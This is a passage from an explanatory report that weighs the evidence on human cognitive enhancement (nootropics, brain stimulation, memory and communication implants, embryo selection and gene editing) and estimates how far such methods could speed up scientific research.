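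The volunteers' better mood may explain why users believe in these drugs more than the trials justify. A trial by Bowman and colleagues, *Not so smart?* (2023), tested thinking closer to the kind research requires. Forty healthy adults had to pack the most valuable combination of items into a limited space, a task that gets very hard as the number of items rises. On the drugs, they spent more time and made more moves, but the quality of their effort fell.

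### Electrical stimulation through the skull

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp. The skin and skull divert most of it. The rest is too weak to make neurons fire, but it can make them slightly more or less likely to fire. A related method uses an alternating current tuned to the brain's rhythms.

In 2015, Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter reviewed studies of single sessions of direct-current stimulation in healthy adults. They pooled results for every cognitive outcome that at least two independent research groups had tested, and found no reliable effect on any. Other reviewers have objected to how they combined the studies, but even favourable reviews report only modest effects that vary with the task and electrode position.

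Repeated sessions of alternating current have given better results. Grover and colleagues (2022) stimulated healthy people aged 65 and over for 20 minutes a day on four days while they memorised lists of words. Participants recalled more words from either the beginning or the end of the lists, depending on the site and frequency of stimulation, and the gain was still present a month later. Such a result is rare in healthy people. But memory for word lists declines with age, so these participants had lost some ability that could be restored, and nobody has shown that the benefit extends to reasoning or to young adults.

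### How an implant reads from and writes to the brain

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode a fraction of a millimetre away can pick up the spikes of single cells, while one on the surface of the brain picks up the combined activity of thousands. To calibrate the software that turns these signals into commands, the user tries to make a series of movements, such as pressing imaginary keys, and the software records the pattern of activity that accompanies each. It then uses these patterns to infer what the user is trying to do.

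Electrodes can also stimulate the brain, using a small current to make nearby neurons fire. But the current affects all the neurons within reach, and neighbouring neurons often do different jobs. Reading a signal for "move left" only requires a pattern that reliably accompanies the intention. Improving someone's reasoning by stimulation would require knowing which pattern of activity amounts to better reasoning, and being able to produce it. Neuroscientists are closest to this with memory.

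### Implants for memory

The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, helps turn experiences into lasting memories. Signals pass from one of its regions, CA3, to another, CA1, and then to the rest of the brain. A hippocampal memory prosthesis is meant to do the work of the connection between CA3 and CA1. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* defines it as a closed-loop system (one that adjusts its stimulation to the brain activity it records) that bypasses damaged parts of the hippocampus. Ordinary deep brain stimulation, by contrast, delivers the same regular pulses whatever the brain is doing.

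*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* describes a method in which researchers record from the hippocampal regions CA3 and CA1 while a patient memorises something, and fit a mathematical model that predicts CA1's firing from CA3's. Then they stimulate CA1 with the pattern that the model associates with successful memory. The group had earlier tried the method in rodents and monkeys.

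Robert Hampson, Dong Song and colleagues published the first human results in 2018. Their subjects were people with epilepsy whose doctors had already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Each patient saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation with the patient's own pattern improved performance by 37% compared with trials without stimulation. In a later test with a longer delay, the improvement was about 35%.

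These are large effects, but the group was small and many people with this kind of epilepsy have impaired memories. The model also has to be fitted to each patient. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) tested a variant that uses a fixed pattern for each category of image, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed significantly in only about a fifth of the combinations of patient and category.

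In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (2018), Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues asked 25 epilepsy patients to learn lists of words, and trained software on each patient's brain activity to recognise patterns that tended to precede forgetting. In later sessions, the software triggered stimulation of the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, only when it detected such a pattern. The patients recalled about 15% more words than they did without stimulation.

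The timing appears to matter a lot. When Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 patients without regard to the brain's state, memory got worse. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* also calls timing and exact placement critical. Ezzyat's system brought memory at bad moments up to an ordinary level, but the experiment gave no sign that stimulation could raise memory above a person's own best, so a healthy person who rarely lapses would have less to gain.

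The closest result to a general improvement in thinking comes from people with brain injuries. Schiff and colleagues (2023) recruited people who still had difficulty with attention and planning years after an accident, and implanted electrodes in their thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. All five who completed the treatment became 15% to 52% faster at a test that requires joining numbers and letters in alternating order. They were recovering a lost ability, and the trial was designed to test feasibility.

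*Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review from 2026, calls current memory devices "still largely exploratory", because scientists don't fully understand how human memory works.

No published trial has shown that an implant raises a healthy person's reasoning ability, partly because nobody has run a suitable one. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and ethics committees accept those risks for people with severe paralysis or epilepsy because they stand to gain a great deal. There is therefore no direct evidence that such an implant is impossible, and no measured effect from which to calculate the strength of a self-improvement loop.

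### Implants for communication

Implants that read from the brain have advanced much further. The best-known developer is Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded. A robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement, and a device set in the skull transmits the signals wirelessly. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's publications, Neuralink implanted its first participant in January 2024 and had 21 participants by January 2026. Some of the first participant's threads pulled out of his brain. The company says later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 people and that it has recorded no serious adverse events related to the device.

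In late November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study that normally provides the main evidence for approval. The company already had more than 30 participants in earlier studies. The new trial, LINK, is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. It will measure safety and whether users become more independent in daily life, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the company did not say how many people will take part or when the trial will end, and that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant.

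Synchron, a competitor of Neuralink, makes the Stentrode, which reaches the brain through a blood vessel, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported in June that the company had raised $200 million and was preparing a pivotal trial for the same year. Neuralink called LINK the first such trial in the United States, which implies that Synchron's had not begun by late November. Another competitor, Paradromics, records from individual neurons. It completed its first long-term implantation in June 2026, in an early feasibility study, and says the participant now sends text messages and makes phone calls with a synthesised voice (Paradromics, 2026).

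The most useful measure of these devices is how fast people can communicate with them. In March 2026, BrainGate, a consortium of universities and hospitals, published results for an implant that lets people type by attempting finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) gives a top speed of 22 words per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. Participants needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate it. Neuralink reports up to 40 words per minute with a similar method and, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), hopes to reach 140 with an implant that decodes speech. Such implants use signals from the brain areas that control the mouth and face. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* compares their speeds with those of ordinary communication.

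| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Attempted finger movements (BrainGate, faster participant) | 22 |
| Typing on a smartphone by hand | 36 |
| Imagined finger movements (Neuralink, company figure) | up to 40 |
| Speech implant with a vocabulary of 125,000 words | 62 |
| Speech implant with a vocabulary of 1,024 words | 78 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |

These speeds are a large improvement for someone who can't speak or move, but every implant in the table would be slower than talking for a healthy person. Typing by implant was slower than talking even for BrainGate's faster typist. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that this person had a spinal cord injury but could still speak, and that the participant who had lost the ability to speak typed more slowly.

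Neuralink has reported that one participant with its brain implant exceeded 10 bits per second within his first week, compared with the 8 to 10 that able-bodied people transmit with a computer mouse. The score depends on choosing targets on a screen, so it measures cursor control rather than how well the user thinks.

### Would a faster connection make people think faster?

Musk hopes Neuralink will do more than help people with paralysis. He has argued that people have a "bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow to communicate with computers, and that a direct link to the brain would let people keep up with AI.

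Bostrom raised doubts about this in the second chapter of *Superintelligence*. He pointed to the medical risks and argued that healthy people can get most of what an implant would offer from devices outside the body, such as a screen for reading information from the internet. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large amount of brain tissue is specialised for interpreting them, so a new input wouldn't remove the bottleneck, which is making sense of the information. He also thought it would be hard to pass thoughts directly between a brain and a computer, or between two brains. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing concepts, so a device would have to learn what the patterns in a particular brain mean.

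Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human thought and action proceed at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. For example, an expert typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist transmits about 10 bits per second.

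Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record-holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with almost no movement. People reach about 18 bits per second when memorising shuffled packs of cards and about 5 when memorising binary digits, while the senses take in about a billion.

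Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through Neuralink's electrodes at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead. They use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that our inner life is much richer than anything we can express. By their measure, 12 words of English per minute is one bit per second, so Neuralink's fastest typists transmit a little over 3 bits per second, and the fastest speech implant in the table transmits 6.5. Doubling or tripling these rates would bring users up to the ordinary human level, and if Zheng and Meister are right, further improvements to the device would then add little.

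The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 to about 50, and it gives 13 for listening to English but 39 for speech in 17 languages. Much of the gap between those last two figures depends on how much is subtracted for the predictability of language. This uncertainty matters little for Musk's argument, though, because a factor of four does little to support a promised gain of several orders of magnitude.

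Critics have mostly objected to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk and recover from a stumble would give a much higher rate. That is true of the nervous system as a whole, but Zheng and Meister deliberately counted only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, and balance doesn't limit a scientist's research.

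Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in high-capacity implants, replies at greater length in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He accepts that behaviour runs at a low rate but argues that reading it still takes a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to capture the few characters on a number plate. He adds that people value seeing a face or moving a limb for themselves, which a few bits of description or command can't replace. These points justify better implants for patients, but they don't support the idea that people would think faster. Angle himself says that the low rate undermines the idea that the body holds back the mind.

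Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that an implant might tap. Jiang still expects diminishing returns, because more electrodes would improve the recording without speeding up the user's choice of what to say. The brain prepares many words that a person never decides to say, and an implant that picked them up would still have to wait for the user to choose and confirm which ones to express.

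Jiang is also sceptical about writing skills directly into the brain. Playing the piano depends on the player's own hands, muscles and hearing, so a pattern copied from one pianist's brain would not fit another's body. Stimulation might speed up learning, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could transfer purely factual knowledge.

The 10-bit estimate applies to implants that carry information between a brain and a computer. It doesn't rule out an implant that improves thinking itself, for instance by enlarging working memory or preventing lapses of attention. Such an implant would help the loop much more than a faster keyboard would, because researchers who type at the same speed can have ideas of very different value. The memory experiments are the only step towards such an implant so far.

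### Choosing among embryos

Genetic methods act before birth, so they can't help people already alive. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs and transfers one embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up many small genetic differences. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

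The expected gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how well the score predicts those differences. Suppose the score explains a fraction R² of the variance in IQ across the population. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is 15 for IQ, so the predicted part of IQ has a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Embryos of the same parents vary less than unrelated people, because only about half of the relevant genetic variance lies within families. Their predicted IQs therefore have a standard deviation of about 15 × √(R²/2).

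Choosing the best of *n* embryos gives an advantage over their average of

expected gain = E(*n*) × 15 × √(R²/2)

where E(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ten embryos E(*n*) is 1.54. If the score explains 10% of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

| Embryos | R² = 5% | R² = 10% | R² = 20% | R² = 50% |
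|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain from selection. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only about 60%, and few couples produce even ten viable embryos. Quadrupling the variance that the genetic score explains doubles the gain.

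The figures in the right-hand column come from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which assumed that geneticists would eventually be able to predict IQ almost as well as inherited differences allow. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), by Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, used the genetic scores available at the time and estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. The formula gives the same result for five embryos and a score that explains 4% of the variance, so the two papers' estimates differ because of how accurate a score each assumed, not the mathematics.

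Individual results can also differ greatly from the average gain by chance. Karavani and colleagues tested this in 28 large families, with an average of ten adult children each. They studied height because genetic scores predict it better than they predict IQ. In most of the families, the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

Nucleus Genomics began selling embryo analysis that included IQ in June 2025, for about $6,000. Herasight, which launched publicly the following month, reported a score that explained about a sixth of the variance in measured cognitive ability. By the formula, choosing among ten embryos with that score would gain six to seven points. Herasight's own scientists validated the score. Shai Carmi, a statistical geneticist who worked on the 2019 study, gave The Wall Street Journal an estimate of three to four points for the scores then available.

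Part of the disagreement is about whether scores predict differences between siblings as well as differences between strangers. A score can predict IQ partly by reflecting differences in upbringing. Parents with genes associated with education tend to provide more books and better schools, and those advantages go to all their children whichever embryo they choose. In a study of British twins, Selzam and colleagues (2019) found that scores for cognitive and educational traits predicted differences between families about 60% more strongly than differences between siblings. If the same ratio applied to the example with ten embryos and an R² of 10%, the gain would fall from about 5 points to a little over 3.

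No independent trial has followed children born from selected embryos to see how they turn out, and such a trial would take years. The best embryo may fail to implant, in which case the parents have to use the next one. Selecting for IQ can also shift other traits, because many genetic variants affect several traits.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered a much stronger method. If scientists could grow eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, they could select the best embryo, make new eggs and sperm from its cells, and repeat the process without waiting for anyone to grow up. They calculated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by as much as 65 points, though diminishing returns would probably reduce the gain. Nobody has yet made working human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Predictions so far above the normal range are also untested, because the scores used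 to choose embryos are based on data from people within that range.

### Editing many genes

Editing could in principle create new genetic combinations, whereas selection can only choose among those that two parents happen to produce. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated that changing a fairly small number of variants in an embryo at once could, in theory, greatly reduce the risk of coronary artery disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and several other illnesses. They regard the technique as speculative but think it could become feasible within three decades.

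Their calculations are about disease. Intelligence would be harder to change, because each known variant linked to it usually changes IQ by a small fraction of a point, whereas several of the diseases have some variants with large effects. If each edit raised IQ by a fifth of a point and the effects added up, a gain of 20 points would take 100 edits.

Editors would also have to know which variants cause the difference. A polygenic score can work well using variants that are usually inherited with nearby causal ones, but changing those markers would do nothing. Even a correct edit could cause harm, because a variant that lowers the risk of one disease can raise the risk of another. Visscher and colleagues count this among the main hazards. The editing itself can also go wrong. Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) found that cutting DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR often caused human embryos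 to lose all or part of a chromosome. Newer tools that change single letters avoid most such cuts, but they can still alter the wrong site or edit only some of the embryo's cells, and any mistake could pass to later generations.

Selection and editing also have a very long generation time. A child born after either procedure would need about 25 years to become a researcher, so a century would allow about four cycles of recursive improvement.

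## How much faster research goes when researchers are more able

Extra IQ points help the self-improvement loop only if they lead to more discoveries. Nobody has tested this by making some researchers more able and comparing their work with their colleagues' over many years. Economists and psychologists have instead followed people who already differed in ability.

### Olympiad competitors and precocious children

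Some of the best data come from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Each country enters up to six students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and counted their later doctorates, papers and citations in mathematics.

The average score was 16 out of 42, and 22% of competitors earned a mathematics doctorate. Each additional point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning that doctorate, about 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. At that rate, a competitor who scored 11 points (one standard deviation) higher than another would publish about a third more and collect about 60% more citations. Part of this difference arises because higher scorers were more likely to enter the profession, and competitors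 who left mathematics usually published nothing in it.

The differences were much larger for outstanding work. Gold medallists who earned a doctorate were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. Only about 0.2% of competitors won a Fields Medal, so this ratio depends on a handful of people. But scores on the hardest problems also predicted later achievement better than scores on easier ones did.

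A high score might help a career partly because the medal it earns impresses universities. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing students who narrowly won a medal, or a better medal, with students who narrowly missed it. They found no sign that the medal itself made a difference, though the estimates were imprecise. They also point out that a score reflects practice as well as innate ability, so it doesn't measure only what an implant or a genetic method would change.

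The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth covers a wider range of careers. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reviews its results for more than 5,000 people in five groups. The researchers gave children the SAT, an American university entrance test, before they turned 13, and recruited those in the top 1% for their age. A Templeton Foundation summary reports a striking correlation between these early scores and later academic, creative and financial success.

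This is evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold, because everyone in the study was already far above average. It doesn't show how much of their later success was due to ability, because the project also developed ways of teaching gifted children, and children with very high scores may have received more help from parents and schools.

### Ability, schooling and opportunity

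Researchers can use much larger studies of inventors to compare ability with family background. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million American inventors. Children of parents in the top 1% by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children of parents with below-median income.

The economists also had test scores for about 430,000 children who attended New York City's public schools. Mathematics scores at about age eight predicted who would later hold a patent. But 1.93 out of every 1,000 children from the richest fifth of families became inventors, compared with 0.52 out of every 1,000 from the rest. If the poorer children had had the same scores as the richer ones, their rate would have risen only to 0.96, so differences in early scores accounted for less than a third of the gap. Scores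 at about age 13 accounted for nearly half, perhaps because the poorer children had fallen behind at school in the meantime.

Contact with inventors seems to explain part of the rest. Children whose families moved to areas with many inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves, and the effect was larger the younger they were when they moved. Children also tended to patent in the same narrow field as their parents. Genes probably don't make someone better at inventing amplifiers than antennas, so Bell and colleagues attribute this pattern to what children saw and learned at home.

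In Finland, where university is free and incomes are more equal, children of rich parents are also about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the poorest. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Education and Invention*, studied 1.45 million Finns and found that most of this association disappeared once they controlled for the parents' education. To test whether parental education was a cause, they used the distance from a parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19, because living close to a university makes a degree more likely for reasons that have little to do with talent. They found that a parent's degree greatly increased a child's chance of becoming an inventor. The effect weakened after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the 1970s.

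The Finnish army tests the IQ of conscripts, so the same economists could compare IQ with schooling directly. *Living the American Dream in Finland*, a preliminary paper by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2016), attributed 82% of the variation it could explain to a person's own education and 17% to IQ. This probably understates the role of ability, because more able people tend to study for longer, and the calculation credits the effect of that extra study to education. The distinction still matters when choosing a method of enhancement, because a child with a genetic advantage could benefit from it throughout school and university, whereas an adult who receives an implant has already finished both.

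Opportunity matters even for exceptional people. In the olympiad data, competitors from low-income countries produced about 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than competitors from rich countries with the same score. By Agarwal and Gaule's estimates, the shortfall in publications equals the effect of scoring 12 or 13 fewer points. The cause could be weaker universities, better-paid work elsewhere or a difference in interests. Raising ability would produce fewer discoveries where able people can't become researchers.

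### A small rise in the average and a large rise at the top

A small gain for everyone would greatly increase the number of people with very high IQ scores. Scores roughly follow a bell curve. A score of 145 is three standard deviations above the average, and about 0.13% of people exceed it. If everyone gained five points, 145 would be 2.67 standard deviations above the new average, and about 0.38% would exceed it.

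| IQ above | Share now | Share after a gain of 5 points | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15.9% | 25.2% | 1.6 times |
| 130 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 2.1 times |
| 145 | 0.13% | 0.38% | 2.8 times |
| 160 | 0.003% | 0.012% | 3.9 times |

This could matter for science because researchers come disproportionately from the upper end of the range. Agarwal and Gaule mention reports that people with doctorates in physics have an average IQ of around 140.

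The calculation assumes that everyone gains the same amount. If only a tenth of the population used the method, the share above 145 would rise from 0.13% to 0.16%. The share would also rise less if the method helped low scorers more than high scorers, which might be true of a treatment that prevents lapses of attention.

A five-point gain in IQ would nearly triple the number of people above 145, but it might raise the number of discoveries by much less, because someone who moves from 142 to 147 is only slightly more able than before. The effect on discovery depends on how steeply research output rises with IQ, which nobody has measured. If output doubles with every 15 points, a five-point gain multiplies each person's output, and therefore the total, by the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. If output rises tenfold with every 15 points, the total slightly more than doubles. The total would nearly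 triple only if output rose more than twentyfold with every 15 points, or if people below 145 discovered nothing and everyone above it discovered equally much.

Several things would reduce the gain further. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and with the λ of 0.6 used earlier, three times as many equally good researchers would make progress only 1.9 times as fast. They would also need more laboratories, telescopes and assistants. In a field with a fixed number of university posts, more able newcomers partly replace people who would otherwise have held them. Agarwal and Gaule cite evidence that this happened to American mathematicians when talented colleagues arrived from the former Soviet Union. The newcomers could still speed up mathematics, but only to the extent that their work was better than that of the people they displaced.

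Better opportunities might speed up research as much as enhancement would. Bell and colleagues estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. They caution that some of these potential inventors may already do equally valuable work in other careers.

### Did better brains or shared knowledge make the difference?

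Studies of living people can't show the effects of enhancing people beyond the existing human range. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for evidence in human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have landed on the Moon. He infers that fairly modest changes to a brain can produce very large gains in ability.

He also argues that these gains did not become much harder to achieve along the way. Evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as evolution from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain's energy use, about 20% of the body's total, provides further evidence. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, any change that made brains more efficient should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Our ancestors'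 brains grew instead, so more thinking must have remained worth the energy it used.

For differences among modern people, Yudkowsky points to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was presumably less than twice the normal size but who produced far more than twice as much science as an average person. Like Chalmers's example of Turing, this example of one celebrated genius is weak evidence about the typical effect of higher ability.

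A more serious limitation of the evolutionary argument is that selection for better brains shows they helped people survive and reproduce, not that they helped people make discoveries. Yudkowsky accepts that the evolutionary record gives almost no numbers for the returns to larger brains. He also points out that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn through language and writing, so accumulated knowledge explains part of how humans reached the Moon.

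The anthropologist Joseph Henrich develops this explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people owe their success mainly to learning from one another, which lets each generation add to skills that no individual could have invented alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861. When their food ran low, the explorers tried to live on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people ate safely. The explorers were intelligent, but they lacked the knowledge of how to prepare it that local people had built up over many generations, and Burke and Wills both died.

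The two explanations are partly compatible, because people need capable brains to learn a language or improve on an inherited technique. If brains and shared knowledge multiply each other's effects, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. But the explanations have different implications for enhancement. If the great advance came when brains first became good enough to accumulate knowledge, another improvement of the same size need not bring a similar leap, because people can already accumulate knowledge. Technology has also advanced enormously over the past few thousand years with little change in the brain.

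Henrich's view is compatible with more able people speeding up research, since they could add to shared knowledge faster. But it suggests that the size of the research community and how easily its members share ideas may matter just as much. The olympiad and inventor studies are better guides than evolution to the effect of a five-point gain, because a gain that small stays well within the existing range.

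### How fast the human loop could turn

The speed of the human loop depends on how much each turn adds to research output and how long a turn takes. Since nobody has measured either, the estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- Research output per person doubles with every 15 IQ points.
- All researchers eventually receive the enhancement, and each turn adds as many points as the last.
- An embryo takes 25 years to become a researcher. A range of 20 to 30 years would be reasonable.
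- A new implant takes ten years: three for design, six for trials, and one for surgery and adjustment.

The estimated gains from embryo selection come from the calculations in the previous section. The five-point gain from an implant is a guess, because no implant has raised a healthy person's reasoning ability.

| Method | Gain per turn | Length of a turn | Output per researcher after one turn | Equivalent yearly growth |
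|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection with a score like today's | 5 points | 25 years | 1.26 times | 0.9% |
| Embryo selection with a near-perfect score | 11.5 points | 25 years | 1.7 times | 2.1% |
| Implant | 5 points | 10 years | 1.26 times | 2.3% |
| Repeated selection using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells | 65 points | 25 years | 20 times | 13% |

The results depend heavily on how much IQ affects output. If 15 IQ points raised output by only a third, embryo selection with a score like today's would add about 0.4% a year. If they raised it tenfold, it would add about 3%. The 18-fold rise in chip research effort between 1971 and 2014 is about 7% a year, so hiring added to research effort faster than any method in the table except the last, which doesn't yet exist. But hiring can't continue at that pace forever, so a slower source of growth could become more important later.

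Embryo selection would also take effect gradually, because the first selected children would join a workforce of older, unselected people. If careers last 40 years, selected people would not fill every research post until about 65 years after the first births, even if all parents used the method from the start.

The loop would accelerate only if abler researchers made each turn shorter or more productive. With embryo selection, they would have little chance to do so. Between 2019 and 2025, ordinary researchers raised the share of IQ differences that the best reported genetic scores could explain from about 4% to about 17%. If they continue to make progress, they may achieve most of the possible improvement before the first selected children finish their doctorates. Better science can also add only so much to each turn, because selecting among ten embryos with even a near-perfect score gives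 a gain of less than 12 IQ points.

The supply of useful genetic variants would last longer. If 10,000 variants affected IQ equally and additively, and each were present in half of the gene pool, an embryo with the favourable version of every variant would be about 140 genetic standard deviations above average. Choosing among ten embryos achieves only a tiny part of that gain. Long before anyone got close to the limit, the effects would probably stop simply adding up, and variants that help with IQ might start to damage health. Repeated selection within one family would run out of useful variants sooner, because it can use only those the original parents carried.

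Implants offer a faster loop because adults could use them as soon as they were available. More able engineers might also improve an implant's software without another operation. But greater ability wouldn't shorten the follow-up period of a trial. Even if researchers became so able that design took no time, each turn of the loop would take seven years instead of ten, and yearly growth in output would rise only from 2.3% to 3.4%. Much faster growth would require larger gains per turn or a way to test brain implants safely in much less time.

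On these assumptions, human enhancement would raise research output in steps, starting a decade or more from now for implants and a generation from now for embryos. If each step raised output per researcher by about the same percentage, that output would grow exponentially but slowly. Technological progress could still slow as ideas got harder to find. The speed-up would be valuable over a century but would fall well short of an intelligence explosion.

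Repeated selection with stem cells is the main method that could produce much larger gains. If it worked as Shulman and Bostrom calculated, and if output continued to double with every 15 IQ points far beyond the range that anyone has studied, one generation could produce researchers 20 times as productive as today's. They would still have to wait about 25 years for children with any further genetic improvement to grow up and join them.

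## What a world with cheap cognitive implants would look like

Suppose a company starts selling a brain implant that is safe for healthy people and clearly improves their memory and reasoning, for about the price of a smartphone, including the operation. Present devices are far from this. They aim to restore lost abilities, and no trial has shown that one improves a healthy person's reasoning.

The consequences would depend mainly on how much the implant helped. The table shows three possible gains, assuming that everyone gets the implant, that everyone gains equally, and, as before, that research output per person doubles with every 15 IQ points. IQs are on today's scale, on which physicists with doctorates reportedly average about 140.

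| Gain for everyone | Where an average person would rank among people today | Share of people above 140 | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50th percentile | 0.4% | 1 |
| 5 points | 63rd percentile | 1% | 1.26 times |
| 15 points | 84th percentile | 5% | 2 times |
| 30 points | 98th percentile | 25% | 4 times |

### Gains that cancel out and gains that add up

Someone who buys an implant might hope to earn more. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009), a survey of the methods and their ethics, cites an estimate that each IQ point is associated with 2.1% more income for men and 3.6% more for women. At those rates, five points would mean about 11% more income for a man and 19% more for a woman.

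But the estimate compares people with different scores in the same economy, so part of the extra income may come from outranking others. If twenty surgeons with implants apply for one post, nineteen still won't get it. A good is positional if its value depends on other people not having it. Bostrom and Sandberg write that if cognitive enhancement were purely positional, it would be a waste of money, because people would buy it only to keep their place.

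They argue that most mental abilities are not like this. A good memory is useful however good other people's memories are, and abler people could solve problems that affect everyone. Douglas, Kahane and Savulescu write in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* that opponents of enhancement often assume its benefits go mainly to the people who use it. The philosopher Allen Buchanan named this the Personal Goods Assumption and rejects it because more productive people also benefit the rest of society. Douglas and colleagues add that enhancement could make people better citizens.

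*The Social and Economic Impacts of Cognitive Enhancements* (Sandberg and Savulescu, 2011) divides the economic effects into smaller losses, gains for individuals and gains for society. Smaller losses are the clearest case of a benefit that isn't positional. If a nurse misreads fewer doses, patients are safer and no other nurse is worse off.

Small improvements in accuracy matter most where many people's work has to fit together. *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects* (Anomaly and Jones, 2020) illustrates this with the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple version, a product is worthless unless every task in making it goes right. If there are 100 tasks and workers get each one right 99% of the time, they make a good product 37% of the time. If implants halved the error rate, the figure would rise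 to 61%.

Anomaly and Jones mainly argue that a person's prosperity depends heavily on the abilities of the people around them. They wrote about genetic selection, but the claim applies to implants too. Some of their best evidence comes from a laboratory game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each of two players earns more by cheating, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both cheat. When the same pair plays many rounds, cooperating can earn a player more because it encourages the partner to cooperate next time.

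In four experiments, researchers compared the average IQ of each pair of participants with how often the pair cooperated. The correlation was positive in all four and statistically significant in three. In the most recent, Proto and colleagues (2019) tested students' IQ and later paired high scorers with high scorers and low scorers with low scorers, without telling them how they were matched. The high-scoring pairs were much more likely to end up cooperating all the time.

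The evidence about whole countries is weaker. Anomaly and Jones cite studies in which nations with higher average IQ scores have better economic institutions, higher savings and more complex industries. But rich and well-governed countries also give children more schooling, which raises IQ, so wealth and good government probably cause some of the difference in scores. Anomaly and Jones also count as a benefit that Americans with higher IQs are more likely to support market-oriented policies, which will persuade only readers who favour those policies.

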